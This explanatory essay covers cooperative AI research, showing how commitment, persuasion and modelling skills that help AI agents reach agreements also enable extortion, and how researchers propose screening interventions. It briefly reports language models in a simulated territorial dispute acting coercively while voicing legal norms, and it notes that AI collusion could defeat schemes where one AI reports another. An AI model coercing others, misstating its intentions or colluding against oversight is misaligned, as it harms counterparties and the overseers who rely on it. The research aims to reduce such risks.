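# Screening AI conflict-reduction interventions for effects on coercive capability

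## Why the skills that prevent conflict also make threats work

Companies, governments and individuals increasingly hand work such as trading, scheduling and negotiating to AI agents, programs that pursue goals with little supervision. When two agents serve different people, their interests usually agree in part and clash in part, which game theorists call a mixed-motive setting. The agents may strike a bargain, or they may deadlock, retaliate or carry out threats, leaving everyone they act for worse off. A fairly small group of researchers studies how to prevent these failures, but many of the skills that help an agent reach and keep agreements also help it extract concessions by force.

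Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works to prevent suffering on a vast scale, argued in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the losses from failed bargaining may grow with the power of the bargainers, and that AI will change how well agents can bind themselves, modify themselves and model one another. That December, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed cooperation as a research field of its own in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). The Cooperative AI Foundation later published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty authors, including Clifton and Hughes. They explain that making each AI faithful to its own user is not enough, because users want different things. CLR's researchers are also motivated by the view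 that threats by powerful AI agents against things altruists value may be among the largest sources of future suffering.

### What makes a conflict costly

The theory comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) pointed out that both sides know beforehand that fighting will be costly, so they should prefer to reach the same settlement without it, yet wars recur. Clifton applied this puzzle to AI in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series with Martin and DiGiovanni. He calls a conflict costly if every party would have preferred some other available outcome.

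Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could be better for some party without being worse for another. This covers an overfished lake as well as a war. They cite GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which groups of language-model agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best of the 15 models tested had a survival rate of only 54%, meaning that in nearly half the runs the agents used up the resource they depended on. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the figure is better evidence that such failures happen than of how often they happen now.

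Suppose two AI agents, A and B, act for rival companies that must divide 100 units of electricity from a shared plant. If talks fail, each can try to shut the other out. A would win that fight with probability 0.6, the winner would get all 100 units, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. A can then expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units from a fight, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Both do better than fighting under any division that gives A more than 50 units and less than 70. This range is 20 units wide because a peaceful deal saves the 20 units they would together lose by fighting.

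### Why rational agents fight anyway

Building on Fearon's account, Clifton names four causes of conflict: private information, inability to commit, miscoordination and conflict-prone preferences. He believes these are the only possible causes for agents that maximise their expected gains, apart from a few implausible edge cases. The electricity dispute can lead to conflict for any of these reasons.

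In this theory, private information is what an agent knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that its counterpart does not. Suppose A cannot tell whether a fight would cost B 10 units or 35. A tough B, with the lower cost, will accept any share of at least 30. A soft B, with the higher cost, will settle for 5. A can play safe and demand 70, or gamble and demand 95, which only a soft B would accept. Gambling gives A more on average if A thinks the chance of a soft B is above four in nine. If A gambles and B turns out to be tough, they fight, even though both would have preferred a split of 60 for A and 40 for B. B cannot prevent this just by saying it is tough, because a soft B would say the same. This incentive to misrepresent is central to Fearon's explanation, because without it the two sides could resolve the uncertainty by talking.

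Two sides can end up fighting because one can't commit to a deal, even when neither is hiding anything. Suppose the companies will divide the electricity next month, and by then an upgrade will have raised A's chance of winning to 0.9. A could then expect 80 units from a fight, so B could hope for at most 20. B can expect 30 by fighting today. A would promise B 35 units to keep the peace, but it will have reason to break that promise after the upgrade. B expects this, so it attacks now. Political scientists call this preventive war.

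Fearon also considered whether conflict occurs because the disputed thing can't be divided, though he found this explanation less convincing. If the plant could serve only one company, A and B could draw lots, with a 60% chance for A. The draw would be worth 60 units to A and 40 to B, which is better for each than fighting. Clifton's 2020 agenda takes a version of this idea from the political scientist Robert Powell, with a trusted war simulator instead of lots. The loser must still honour the result, however, so the companies would again face a commitment problem.

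Miscoordination occurs when agents fail to reach a peaceful agreement that was available to them. In the central example, each side commits too soon. A commits to fight unless it gets at least 65 of the 100 units a plant produces, and B simultaneously commits to fight unless it gets at least 45. Either demand alone would have left room for a deal, but together they total 110 units, so the agents fight. Researchers call these incompatible demands. The danger grows if whoever commits first gets a better bargain, because both sides then rush to commit. Clifton's 2020 agenda compares this commitment race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each has reason to throw the steering wheel out of the window before the other does.

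Conflict-prone preferences instead shrink the set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose B is spiteful, and dislikes each unit A gets as much as it likes a unit of its own. B would now rather fight than let A have more than 60 units, so the range of possible deals falls from 20 units to 10. If B cared only about A's losses, the range would vanish. Clifton thinks such extremes are unlikely, and worries more about milder spite or a taste for risk, which leaves less room for error when another cause of conflict is also present.

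This analysis assumes that agents calculate which action is best for them. Clifton's agenda notes that systems with humans in the loop, or systems that emerge from evolutionary training, may instead follow rules of thumb that models of calculating agents don't capture. The four causes can still suggest where conflict may start in these systems, but the list may not be complete.

### Understanding and communication

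Dafoe and colleagues group the social skills that might help agents remove the causes of conflict under four headings: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They warn that each can also serve coercion, which they define as getting something from another party through threats or force. They argue this by example and ran no experiments to measure how closely the peaceful and coercive uses go together. The examples are still persuasive, and the electricity dispute shows how the overlap arises.

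Understanding means predicting what other agents will do, or grasping the beliefs and preferences behind their behaviour. It helps agents reach agreement. If A knew how much B would lose in a fight, it would demand no more than 70 units from a tough B, and would not take the gamble that led to war. But A could also demand 95 units from a soft B with complete confidence, leaving B with 5 units instead of the 30 it may well get from a cautious A that doesn't know its losses. Better understanding therefore prevents the fight but makes a soft B far easier to exploit. Dafoe and colleagues make the more general point that an agent that wants to coerce another gains a great deal from knowing where its target is vulnerable.

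Communication is easy when interests coincide, because nobody has a reason to lie. In mixed-motive settings, an agent must also be able to get others to believe it and to tell when they are deceiving it. If B is tough and can convince A of this, they avoid a pointless fight, but the same skill lets a soft B get 30 units instead of 5 by bluffing. A threat also works only if its target understands and believes it. Dafoe and colleagues therefore see no easy way to train an agent in honest persuasion under conflicting interests without also training the skills that deceivers and extortionists use.

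### One device for promises and threats

Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as an agent binding itself to a course of action so that it either cannot back out or would lose something by doing so. The commitment is credible if others believe the agent will follow through. It may be conditional, meaning that what the agent does depends on what others do.

Conditional commitments can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both cheat than if neither does. Suppose A and B have agreed on a division, and each must decide whether to keep to its share or overdraw. The payoffs below come from Dafoe and colleagues, with A's listed first in each pair.

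| | B keeps to its share | B overdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to its share** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A overdraws** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps to its share, A gets 1.5 by overdrawing and 1 by keeping to its own share. If B overdraws, A gets 0 by overdrawing and −0.5 by keeping to its share. A therefore overdraws in either case, and B reasons the same way. Both get 0, although they would each have got 1 by keeping to their shares. More information would not help, since each already knows everything about the game. An unconditional promise by A to keep to its share would not help either, because B would overdraw and get 1.5.

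Now suppose A installs a controller on its supply line that B can inspect and that keeps A within its share if and only if B stays within its own. B then gets 0 if it overdraws, because the controller overdraws too, and 1 if it stays within its share. So B stays within its share, A's controller does the same, and the dilemma is resolved even though only A installed a device.

The same controller can run a different rule that damages B's equipment unless B hands over 15 units. Suppose B would lose 20 units from the damage, and A would lose 5 in repairs and legal trouble. Without the controller, B could ignore the demand, because A would only lose by carrying out the threat after B refused. With the controller, B has to choose between losing 15 units and losing 20, so it hands over the 15. A gains 15 units and gives nothing in return. This rule has different content from the earlier one, but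 it uses the same hardware and has the same form, "I will do this if and only if you do that".

B might have installed a controller of its own that refuses all such demands. If A knows of it in time, A has no reason to make the threat, so the commitment protects B. Hammond and colleagues compare this to a policy of refusing to negotiate with terrorists. But if both bind themselves before either learns of the other's rule, A's controller does the damage, and A loses 5 units and B loses 20. Clifton's agenda therefore counts a carried-out threat, much like a war, as a conflict that leaves both sides worse off.

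Even a credible promise can serve coercion. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and Hammond and colleagues observe that it works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data. Victims who expect to lose their files anyway have little reason to pay. Their survey also describes the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders could no longer order one. Its near-automatic operation made the deterrent believable but would have left almost no chance to stop a launch that began by mistake.

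### Institutions

Agents often cannot keep agreements without some outside structure. Dafoe and colleagues call these structures "institutions", which range from informal norms to courts. A and B could let the plant's operator meter both supply lines and fine whoever overdraws. That would change the payoffs in the table and remove the temptation to overdraw, but it would also give great power to whoever controls the meter. If one company captured the operator, it could fine its rival at will. Dafoe and colleagues warn that knowing how to design institutions may help people enforce obedience or serve a narrow set of interests.

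Reputation can also support both cooperation and coercion, since an agent can become known for keeping its word or for carrying out its threats. Hammond and colleagues think the second kind of reputation is harder to build, because the agent must suffer the losses from carrying out its threats and also escape punishment for them. Institutions may therefore favour cooperation more than bare commitment devices do. They still depend on some coercion, since the operator's fine is itself a threat and a contract works because a party that breaks it can expect a penalty. Removing every coercive ability from AI agents would remove some of what makes agreements hold.

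### Which levers to pull

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to leave people better off overall, in which case there may be little need to be selective. They reason that gains in coercive skill should mostly cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons, while gains in cooperation add up. They accept that this argument works best for coercion that only moves wealth around. For destructive coercion, they rely on deterrence and point out that nuclear powers have been careful with each other. But the new abilities do not cancel out in the two-controller example, where the equipment gets wrecked because A and B both acquire the power to bind themselves and use it at the same moment. Gains in cooperative skill also will not always be widely shared.

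The four abilities also only partly match the four causes, one of which, spite, is not a lack of skill. Understanding and communication can reduce the uncertainty behind some conflicts, and commitment can make parties keep peace deals, although Clifton warns that a partial gain in credibility may increase the losses from conflict. Even full credibility does not rule out incompatible demands, because agents must sometimes commit before they know what others have done.

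A developer who wants fewer conflicts could make agents' commitments more credible, train agents to model and persuade one another, teach them to punish cheats, make them more cautious about binding themselves, or keep spite out of their preferences. Some of these interventions clearly make an agent better at threatening others, while others may hardly do so. Dafoe and colleagues asked whether anyone could identify abilities that favour cooperation over coercion, and researchers have since proposed tests to do this. The developer has to decide which of the interventions to use.

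## The tests proposed for choosing interventions

Researchers have proposed at least four ways to choose between interventions. A developer can favour skills that help more with agreement than with coercion, or skills that leave people better off across many situations. It can check whether an intervention makes agents demand more or give more away. It can also change what an agent tends to do without changing its skills. All of these apply an older idea about technology in general.

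### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could still influence how fast technologies develop and in what order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the hazards of other technologies. He called this differential technological development. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted vaccines, protective gear and sensors to come early and biological weapons to come as late as possible.

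In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) applied the idea by advising research funders and regulators to favour technologies that defend against a risk, make a risky technology safer or replace it. Low-emission energy, for example, can replace fossil fuels. This approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but keeps both conditions.

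For the social skills of AI agents, differential progress means advancing beneficial abilities faster than the harmful ones that tend to come with them. This is harder than it is for vaccines and biological weapons, which are separate products, so a government can fund one and not the other. An agent's ability to make others believe its promises is largely the same as its ability to make them believe its threats, so a developer cannot release one before the other. Differential progress is therefore possible only if some versions of a skill favour agreement over coercion.

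### Cooperative bias

Dafoe, one of Sandbrink's co-authors, had already raised this question for AI in 2020, when Dafoe and colleagues asked whether anyone could identify capabilities that are "disproportionately useful" for cooperation that benefits some parties and harms none, rather than for coercion. They tentatively suggested several candidates but gave little argument for most of them.

Their first candidate is skill at cheap talk, which consists of messages that bind nobody and that an agent can send without giving anything up. They reason that an agent can ignore a cheap-talk channel if listening does not benefit it. In the electricity dispute, suppose company A's agent sends company B's agent tips about when power will be plentiful. If the tips mislead B more than they help, B can stop listening and be no worse off than if A had never sent any.

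This protects B only on average, and only if B can track what it gains and loses by listening to A. Suppose B gains 1 unit from each of nine honest tips and loses 5 from a tenth, false one. B is still 4 units ahead and will keep listening, so A can keep benefiting from occasional lies. A better deceiver might keep B listening even when B loses overall. Ignoring a message also doesn't help B against a threat that A has already bound itself to carry out.

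Dafoe and colleagues also suggested trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that can verify observations, and norms against lying. These may help honest agents more than deceivers. Persuasive skill helps both a tough B, which would lose little in a fight, and a soft B that is bluffing, but a tamper-proof reading of B's reserves helps only the tough B, because a soft B has no favourable reading to show. A can guess why the soft B has offered no proof and demand more, so verification favours honesty but does not protect the weak from exploitation.

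For commitment, Dafoe and colleagues asked whether multilateral mechanisms, such as legal contracts, favour cooperation more than unilateral ones do. They did not explain why they might, but the likely reason is that multilateral mechanisms require consent. A contract binds only those who sign it, so each party must expect to do at least as well by signing as by refusing. B would never sign a contract that only required it to give A 15 units. But A could extract those units without B's consent by using a controller that wrecks B's equipment if B refuses to hand them over.

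Consent is a weaker safeguard if A can punish refusal. A could program the controller to do its damage unless B signs, and B would then sign. Avoiding unilateral devices also has a drawback. A single controller installed by A alone was enough to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma between the two companies, whereas a contract would have needed a court or another enforcer.

A developer who used this test would put verification tools and contracts ahead of unilateral commitment devices and general persuasive skill. The test only ranks abilities against each other, so it would give the latter two low priority but not rule them out. Dafoe and colleagues did not offer a way to measure how far an ability favours one use over another. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since funded Sophia Hatz, a conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to develop measures of coercive capability in AI systems.

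Even a clear ranking of interventions might not hold after training. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that strong competition between groups may be a valuable way for agents to learn to cooperate, but they acknowledge that it would probably also make the agents better at coercion.

### Robust welfare improvement

A skill that helps with agreement nine times out of ten can still do more harm than good if the tenth use is destructive enough. A developer can avoid this problem by adding up the effects on everyone instead of comparing types of use. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin took this approach in a March 2022 seminar for the Cooperative AI Foundation. In *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022), they argued that the foundation should work on skills that robustly improve social welfare and not on those that are "dangerously dual-use". They said that knowing whether such progress was happening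 required a rigorous definition and measure, and they presented early-stage work on both, though their published abstract contains no formula.

The Cooperative AI Foundation took up the idea and defines cooperative capabilities as those that increase social welfare "in a wide range of environments". It contrasts them with abilities that are also useful for deceiving, manipulating or disempowering others, and says that defining the skills fully will take more research. Its call for proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, still treats it as an open question how far the beneficial capabilities can be developed separately.

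In the absence of an official formula, one simple version would be to take each environment *e* and compare total welfare with and without the skill:

Δ(*e*) = welfare in *e* with the skill − welfare in *e* without it

A skill would pass if Δ(*e*) were positive in nearly all the environments that matter. This is stricter than requiring a good average. A skill that adds 10 units in each of nine environments and subtracts 60 in a tenth has an average effect of +3, but few people would call it robust.

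The result depends on which environments the test includes. The ability to make conditional commitments would look excellent in a set of Prisoner's Dilemmas, because it solves that game, but much worse if many of the environments offered chances for extortion. A developer would have to choose environments that resemble the ones future agents will operate in, and nobody knows in much detail what those will be.

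The method of adding up welfare matters just as much. When A threatened B's equipment and B handed over 15 units, A gained exactly what B lost, so a simple sum treats successful extortion as harmless. The total falls only when a threat fails and A carries it out, or when the companies spend resources making or resisting threats. Anyone who thinks the extortion itself is bad must give some weight to who gets what, which requires a view on what is fair.

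A strict reading of the welfare test would exclude most of the skills in the previous section, since nearly all of them reduce welfare in some situations, while a loose reading would allow most of them. Clifton and Martin's wording is closer to the strict reading, but the published definitions don't specify when a skill becomes too risky.

### Checking for backfire

CLR has since described two narrower checks, which require a developer to look only at what agents demand from each other. They appear in DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni points out that an attempt to reduce conflict can backfire by leading agents to make higher demands, which are more likely to be incompatible, or by leading an agent to make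 lower demands, which makes it more exploitable.

Suppose that A would normally demand 60 of the 100 units of electricity and B would demand 40. Better commitment technology might lead A to demand 68. The demands would then total 108 and the companies would fight, so the technology would fail the check for higher demands. Training B to be more afraid of fighting might lower its demand to 32. This would avoid a fight but allow A to take another 8 units, so the training would fail the check for exploitability. An intervention that made fights less destructive and left the demands at 60 and 40 would pass both checks.

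DiGiovanni claims this advantage for the main examples of SPIs, with the qualification "all else equal". If A expects fights to be less destructive, it may demand more from the outset, much as an insured driver may take more risks. A developer therefore has to compare A's demand with what A would have demanded if the intervention had never been on offer. No one can observe that second demand directly.

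The checks are more concrete than the welfare test, because researchers can record demands in a bargaining experiment. Researchers can also apply them without arguing about the fair way to divide the electricity. However, the checks take the existing balance of power as given. If B has been giving in to A's threats, an intervention that helps B resist them will raise B's demand and fail the first check, even though many people would consider it an improvement. The checks also don't measure how bad a fight would be, so a weapon that doubled the damage would pass as long as A and B still demanded 60 and 40.

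DiGiovanni uses the two risks to explain why SPIs are attractive, but does not propose rejecting every intervention that carries one of them. Applied more widely, the checks would count against anything that makes agents bolder or more submissive in bargaining, including much of what a developer might do to make them more credible or agreeable.

### Changing what agents tend to do

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* distinguishes what a system can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). An AI might know how to extort money, for example, but have no inclination to do it. The paper's examples of propensities include vengefulness, spite, a desire for influence over other agents and attachment to a particular idea of fairness. If developers can shape propensities, they may not need to separate the peaceful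 uses of a skill from the coercive ones. An agent that understands its rivals could use that knowledge to find good deals and have no desire to exploit their weaknesses.

Dafoe and colleagues asked in 2020 whether researchers could build environments to test how inclined agents are to coerce others. Clifton later proposed finding and removing the training environments that reward conflict-prone preferences, provided that removing them would not make the agents less competitive. For instance, if training selects the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by harming an opponent even if it also harms itself.

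Propensities can be dual-use as well. The foundation's example is punitiveness, which promotes cooperation in some contexts and conflict in others. An agent that is quick to punish cheating can deter others from breaking an agreement, but it can also start a feud over a misunderstanding.

Making agents kind is not enough either. An agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to exploit. The foundation thinks few people would deploy such an agent, and it wants propensities that still lead to mutual benefit when exploiters are around. One of CLR's two checks also covers exploitability.

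It is also hard to know whether a propensity will hold up in new circumstances. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a simulated dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland in which language models acted for the governments involved. The models became more coercive when the scenario included a live opportunity to acquire the territory. In one run, Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, chose coercive actions while citing legal norms in its reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the same role, combined offers of dialogue with coercive moves. The paper treats these mismatches between words and actions as qualitative observations, and a single simulated dispute cannot show how common they are. The results still suggest that developers testing an agent's temperament should vary the scenario and examine the agent's actions as well as its words.

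A more basic limitation is that changing a model's propensities leaves its abilities intact. Someone who obtains the model may be able to use its full skill at coercion by retraining it or just giving it aggressive instructions. This approach therefore offers the most protection when developers keep control of their models and want them to behave well.

### Is screening necessary?

Screening matters less if Dafoe and colleagues are right that large, widely distributed gains in cooperative skill usually leave people better off. They call this the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", and they support it with two theoretical arguments and a historical one.

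The first argument is that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while any harm to outsiders is a side effect. If most people take part, the benefits should often exceed the harm. The second is that mutual gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out. The third is that, historically, larger cooperative structures have generally been more effective than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones, as when single cells joined into organisms and tribes grew into cities and states.

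The historical argument is probably the weakest. It suggests that large cooperative groups tend to win, but it doesn't show that their members were better off. Dafoe and colleagues think that competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions, and the people a growing state conquered would not have counted its internal cooperation as a gain.

Dual-use skills would be much less worrying if the cancellation argument held. In 2002, Bostrom similarly called advances that help offence and defence equally "neutral" for security, unless responsible countries made them, which he considered an advantage. The electricity dispute shows when the argument works. Suppose A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 2, and each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of their combined strength. A's chance is then 3/5, or 0.6. If both sides double their strength, A's chance is 6/10, which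 is still 0.6, so neither side gains an advantage.

If only A doubles its strength, its chance of winning rises to 6/8, or 0.75. A fight still costs each side 10 units, so A can now expect 65 units from fighting instead of 50, and B can expect 15 instead of 30. Every deal that both sides prefer to fighting now gives A at least 65 units. The range of such deals is as wide as before, but B will probably get about 15 units less. If B sees the change coming, it has a reason to attack first.

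The hypothesis thus depends heavily on the gains being widely distributed, and there are reasons to doubt that access will be equal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a future in which the United States acquires AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks well before other countries do. Other governments might fear that the United States would use this advantage to threaten their countries' survival. Within a single country, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a few senior officials could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities and use them to seize power. Both works focus more on general AI capabilities than on cooperative skills, and their scenarios are speculative, but they still make equal access a risky assumption for a developer.

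Equal access may not be enough either, since the same tools can help attackers more than defenders. Hammond and colleagues warn that if AI's offensive cyber abilities grow faster than defences, coercion could become cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect.

Destructive threats raise a different problem. Suppose A and B both double their strength, but their new weapons also double what each side loses in a fight, from 10 units to 20. A still wins with probability 0.6, so A can expect 40 units from fighting and B can expect 20. Both now prefer peace under any division that gives A between 40 and 80 units. This range is 40 units wide, twice what it was, which illustrates the logic of deterrence. But any fight now destroys 40 units in total instead of 20, so the new weapons reduce the expected damage only if they make fights less than half as likely.

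Deterrence might achieve that, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it. A wider range also lets each side commit to a more ambitious demand, and two such demands can easily be incompatible. The nuclear record that Dafoe and colleagues cite is encouraging, but a single nuclear war could outweigh all the wars that deterrence has prevented, so we can infer little about the average result from several decades without one.

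AI companies may develop many of these skills anyway, because customers will pay for them. Research on a skill that is coming regardless does little extra harm, which is another reason to be relaxed about screening. But such research also does little extra good, so this is a better argument for working on something else than for ignoring the dangers. The Cooperative AI Foundation considers whether work would happen without its support when it chooses what to fund.

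### Cooperation at other people's expense

Cooperative skills may serve coercion, but cooperation can also harm people outside the deal even when nobody threatens anyone. Dafoe and colleagues call this exclusion, and give the example of cryptocurrencies and reputation systems that help criminals trust one another. Greater unity within one country can likewise endanger its rivals.

Collusion is cooperation that undermines useful competition. Bidders in an auction may agree to keep prices low, and companies may agree to keep them high. Dafoe and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI pricing systems may make such collusion more likely even if the firms never explicitly communicate. Competition often serves the public by rewarding effort and revealing information, which is why societies forbid students to share exam answers and reviewers to take payment from the people whose work they judge.

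Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as one of three basic ways groups of AI agents can fail, alongside miscoordination and conflict. They also worry about safety schemes that set AI systems against each other. A scheme in which one AI is supposed to report another's misbehaviour relies on the two not cooperating.

Suppose that A and B stop fighting over the plant and agree to raise the price of electricity. Each company gains 10 units, and their customers lose 30. The skills that made the deal possible may look ideal under the bias test, because A and B agreed freely and neither coerced the other. CLR's checks would also miss the problem, because neither company has changed what it demands from the other. The welfare test detects the problem only if it counts the customers, in which case the total falls by 10 units. A developer could also train agents not to collude, but the agents would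 then need to tell a price-fixing deal from a legitimate joint venture.

Wide access to cooperative skills may limit this kind of harm, because customers with capable agents of their own could organise and bargain with the companies. But thousands of customers who each lose a little find it harder to organise than two companies that each gain a lot. Dafoe and colleagues leave open the question of when a particular gain in cooperative ability does more good than harm.

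### One intervention, conflicting verdicts

The tests can disagree even when nobody outside the deal is affected. In an invented example, A and B repeatedly bargain over 100 units of electricity. In 80% of cases they agree to give 60 units to A and 40 to B. In the other 20% they fight, and A can expect 50 units and B 30. On average A gets 58 units and B gets 38, for a total of 96.

B's developer now trains it to accept any offer that is better than fighting. A soon responds by offering B 31 units every time, and B always accepts. The fights stop and the total rises to 100 units, but A now gets 69 of them.

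| Test | Verdict on B's training |
|---|---|
| Cooperative bias | Passes: B settles more often and gains no new way to threaten anyone |
| Robust welfare improvement | Passes, if other situations are similar: the total rises by 4 units |
| CLR's backfire checks | Fails: demands no longer clash, but B loses 7 units to a harder bargainer |
| Changing propensities | Passes as a change in what B tends to do, but fails once exploitability counts |

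*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) introduced a variant of Diplomacy, a board game in which players compete for territory with armies and fleets. In the variant, players could keep fewer military units than their territory would support and earn welfare points each year for the difference. Most of the AI agents tested achieved high welfare by disarming together, but they were also highly exploitable.

The disagreement affects more than fairness, because B's owner can choose which agent to use. An owner who learns that the new agent brings in 31 units instead of 38 has good reason to switch back to the old one, which would restart the fights. The extra 4 units would last only if A's owner compensated B's, or if the developer found a way to prevent the fights without changing how A and B divide the electricity.

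## Making commitments credible and private information disclosable

A promise by A's owner to compensate B's owner would help only if B's owner could rely on it. Many deals that would prevent conflict have the same weakness. An obvious remedy is to make AI agents' commitments more credible and give the agents better ways to prove facts about themselves, such as how well they would do in a fight. CLR's researchers have studied both abilities since 2020 and see promise in them. But they doubt that a general push to improve them would reduce the losses from conflict, and they want progress on cooperative commitments in particular.

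### The case for better commitments

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 post for CLR, Leskelä compared future AI systems to states. According to standard theories of international relations, states repeatedly end up in wars they would all rather avoid because nothing reliably binds them to peace agreements. In peacetime, the same problem leads to arms races and prevents trade between states that don't trust each other. AI systems that could make more binding commitments than governments can might avoid much of this waste.

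*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) also makes a mathematical case, using games in which each player may first choose a device that picks the player's action based on the other player's device. Two devices that each waited for the other would never act, but the paper avoids this circularity and proves that, in any two-player game, such devices can sustain every outcome that is both feasible and individually rational. An outcome is feasible if some combination of actions, possibly chosen at random, produces it. It is individually rational if each player gets at least the payoff it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize that payoff.

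In the Prisoner's Dilemma between companies A and B, either company can secure 0 by overdrawing, so the devices can sustain the outcome in which both keep to their shares and get 1. They can also sustain one in which B always keeps to its share and A overdraws half the time, giving A an average of 1.25 and B 0.25. If A commits first to accepting nothing less, B does better by agreeing and getting 0.25 than by refusing and getting 0.

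The power to do harm also matters because it lowers the payoff the other side can guarantee itself. If A's controller can do 20 units of damage to B's equipment, it becomes individually rational for B to hand over 15 units. Conditional commitments therefore make both fair agreements and extortion possible, and the theorem does not imply that either is more likely. Economists recognized the potential for extortion early. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining, which described irreversible commitment as a possible threat.

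### How partial credibility can increase conflict

Two years after Leskelä's post, Clifton listed improving agents' ability to make credible commitments and disclose private information among the candidate interventions. He argued that perfect commitment and disclosure might remove two of the causes of conflict, but that small improvements could still make conflict worse. More credible commitments could embolden agents to make threats more often, and the overall losses from carried-out threats could rise. The only support he cited was internal game-theoretic modelling at CLR, which is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check its assumptions or the size of the effect.

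An invented model, which is not CLR's, shows how the claim could be true. An agent threatens a target with 30 units of harm unless the target gives in. If the target refuses, the agent carries out the threat with probability *c*, which measures how credible the threat is. The target knows *c*, so it expects to lose 30*c* by refusing. Some targets would lose more than others by giving in, and this loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30. A target gives in if it would lose less than 30*c* by doing so, which happens with probability *c*.

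The agent gains 10 units if the target gives in. It pays 4 to carry out a threat and 2 to set one up. Its expected gain from making a threat is therefore

10*c* − 4*c*(1 − *c*) − 2 = 4*c*² + 6*c* − 2

which is positive once *c* exceeds about 0.28. Below that level the agent makes no threats. Above it, the agent threatens every target, and the chance that the target refuses and suffers the harm is *c*(1 − *c*).

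| Credibility (*c*) | Chance of a carried-out threat | Target's average loss | Threatener's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 (no threats made) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 11.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 14.1 | 4.8 |
| 1.00 | 0 (target always gives in) | 15.0 | 8.0 |

At the threshold, the rate of carried-out threats jumps from 0 to about 0.20. It peaks at 0.25 when *c* is 0.5 and doesn't fall back to 0.20 until *c* reaches about 0.72. A developer who raised credibility from 0.25 to 0.5 would create destructive conflict, and a further large increase would only partly reverse this.

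With perfect credibility, threats are never carried out, but only because extortion always succeeds. This is also when the target loses the most. The threatener gains 8 units and the target loses 15, leaving them 7 units worse off in total than when nobody could make a believable threat. Someone who counted only destructive conflicts would miss this loss and consider the result a complete success.

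The rise and fall depends on the threatener not knowing how much each target would lose by giving in. If it knew, it would threaten only targets that would yield and would never have to carry out a threat. So the harm comes from combining better commitment with private information. The model also leaves out promises, which become more useful as credibility improves, and gives the target no way to commit to refusing. It shows that Clifton's claim is coherent, but does not estimate how often real AI systems would be in the dangerous range.

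Leskelä's forecast gives some reason to worry about that range. Early AI systems might be large and opaque, with little ability to prove their intentions, and only later redesign themselves to be easier to read. Leskelä also expects some pairs of agents to verify each other's commitments much more easily than others, because of similar designs or a shared history. If so, credibility would improve gradually and unevenly, and many agents would spend time in that middle range. Clifton points out that complex AI systems may face basic computational limits on how much they can verify about one another, so developers might not be able to skip straight to near-perfect credibility.

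### Incompatible demands

Even if their commitments were perfectly credible, AIs could still make incompatible demands. DiGiovanni describes two AIs that can each lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before seeing the other's commitment, and neither can then change its own.

Two AIs can both lock in incompatible demands even if each acts sensibly given what it expects the other to do. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that they would split 100 units equally if neither locked in a demand. If only one locks in, it gets 60 and the other settles for 40. If both do, they fight and get 10 each. An AI then does better on average by locking in if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is below 25%. If each expects the other to hold back, both may lock in, and each then gets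 40 units less than it would from an equal split.

Accurate expectations are not enough either. If both sides follow the same strategy and neither can gain by changing it alone, each commits a quarter of the time and they fight in one encounter out of 16. Each then averages 47.5 units, compared with 50 if neither could commit.

DiGiovanni explains why an AI might refuse to make a commitment that it will drop if the other AI's turns out to be incompatible, even though it may seem safer for both to do so. If B knows that A will abandon its demand for 60 whenever the two demands clash, B can lock in 80 and leave A with 20. A may therefore keep its commitment unconditional to avoid inviting a higher demand, and B may reason in the same way. The option to back down is most valuable when the other side doesn't know about it, but an AI whose commitments are easy to verify can't readily hide it.

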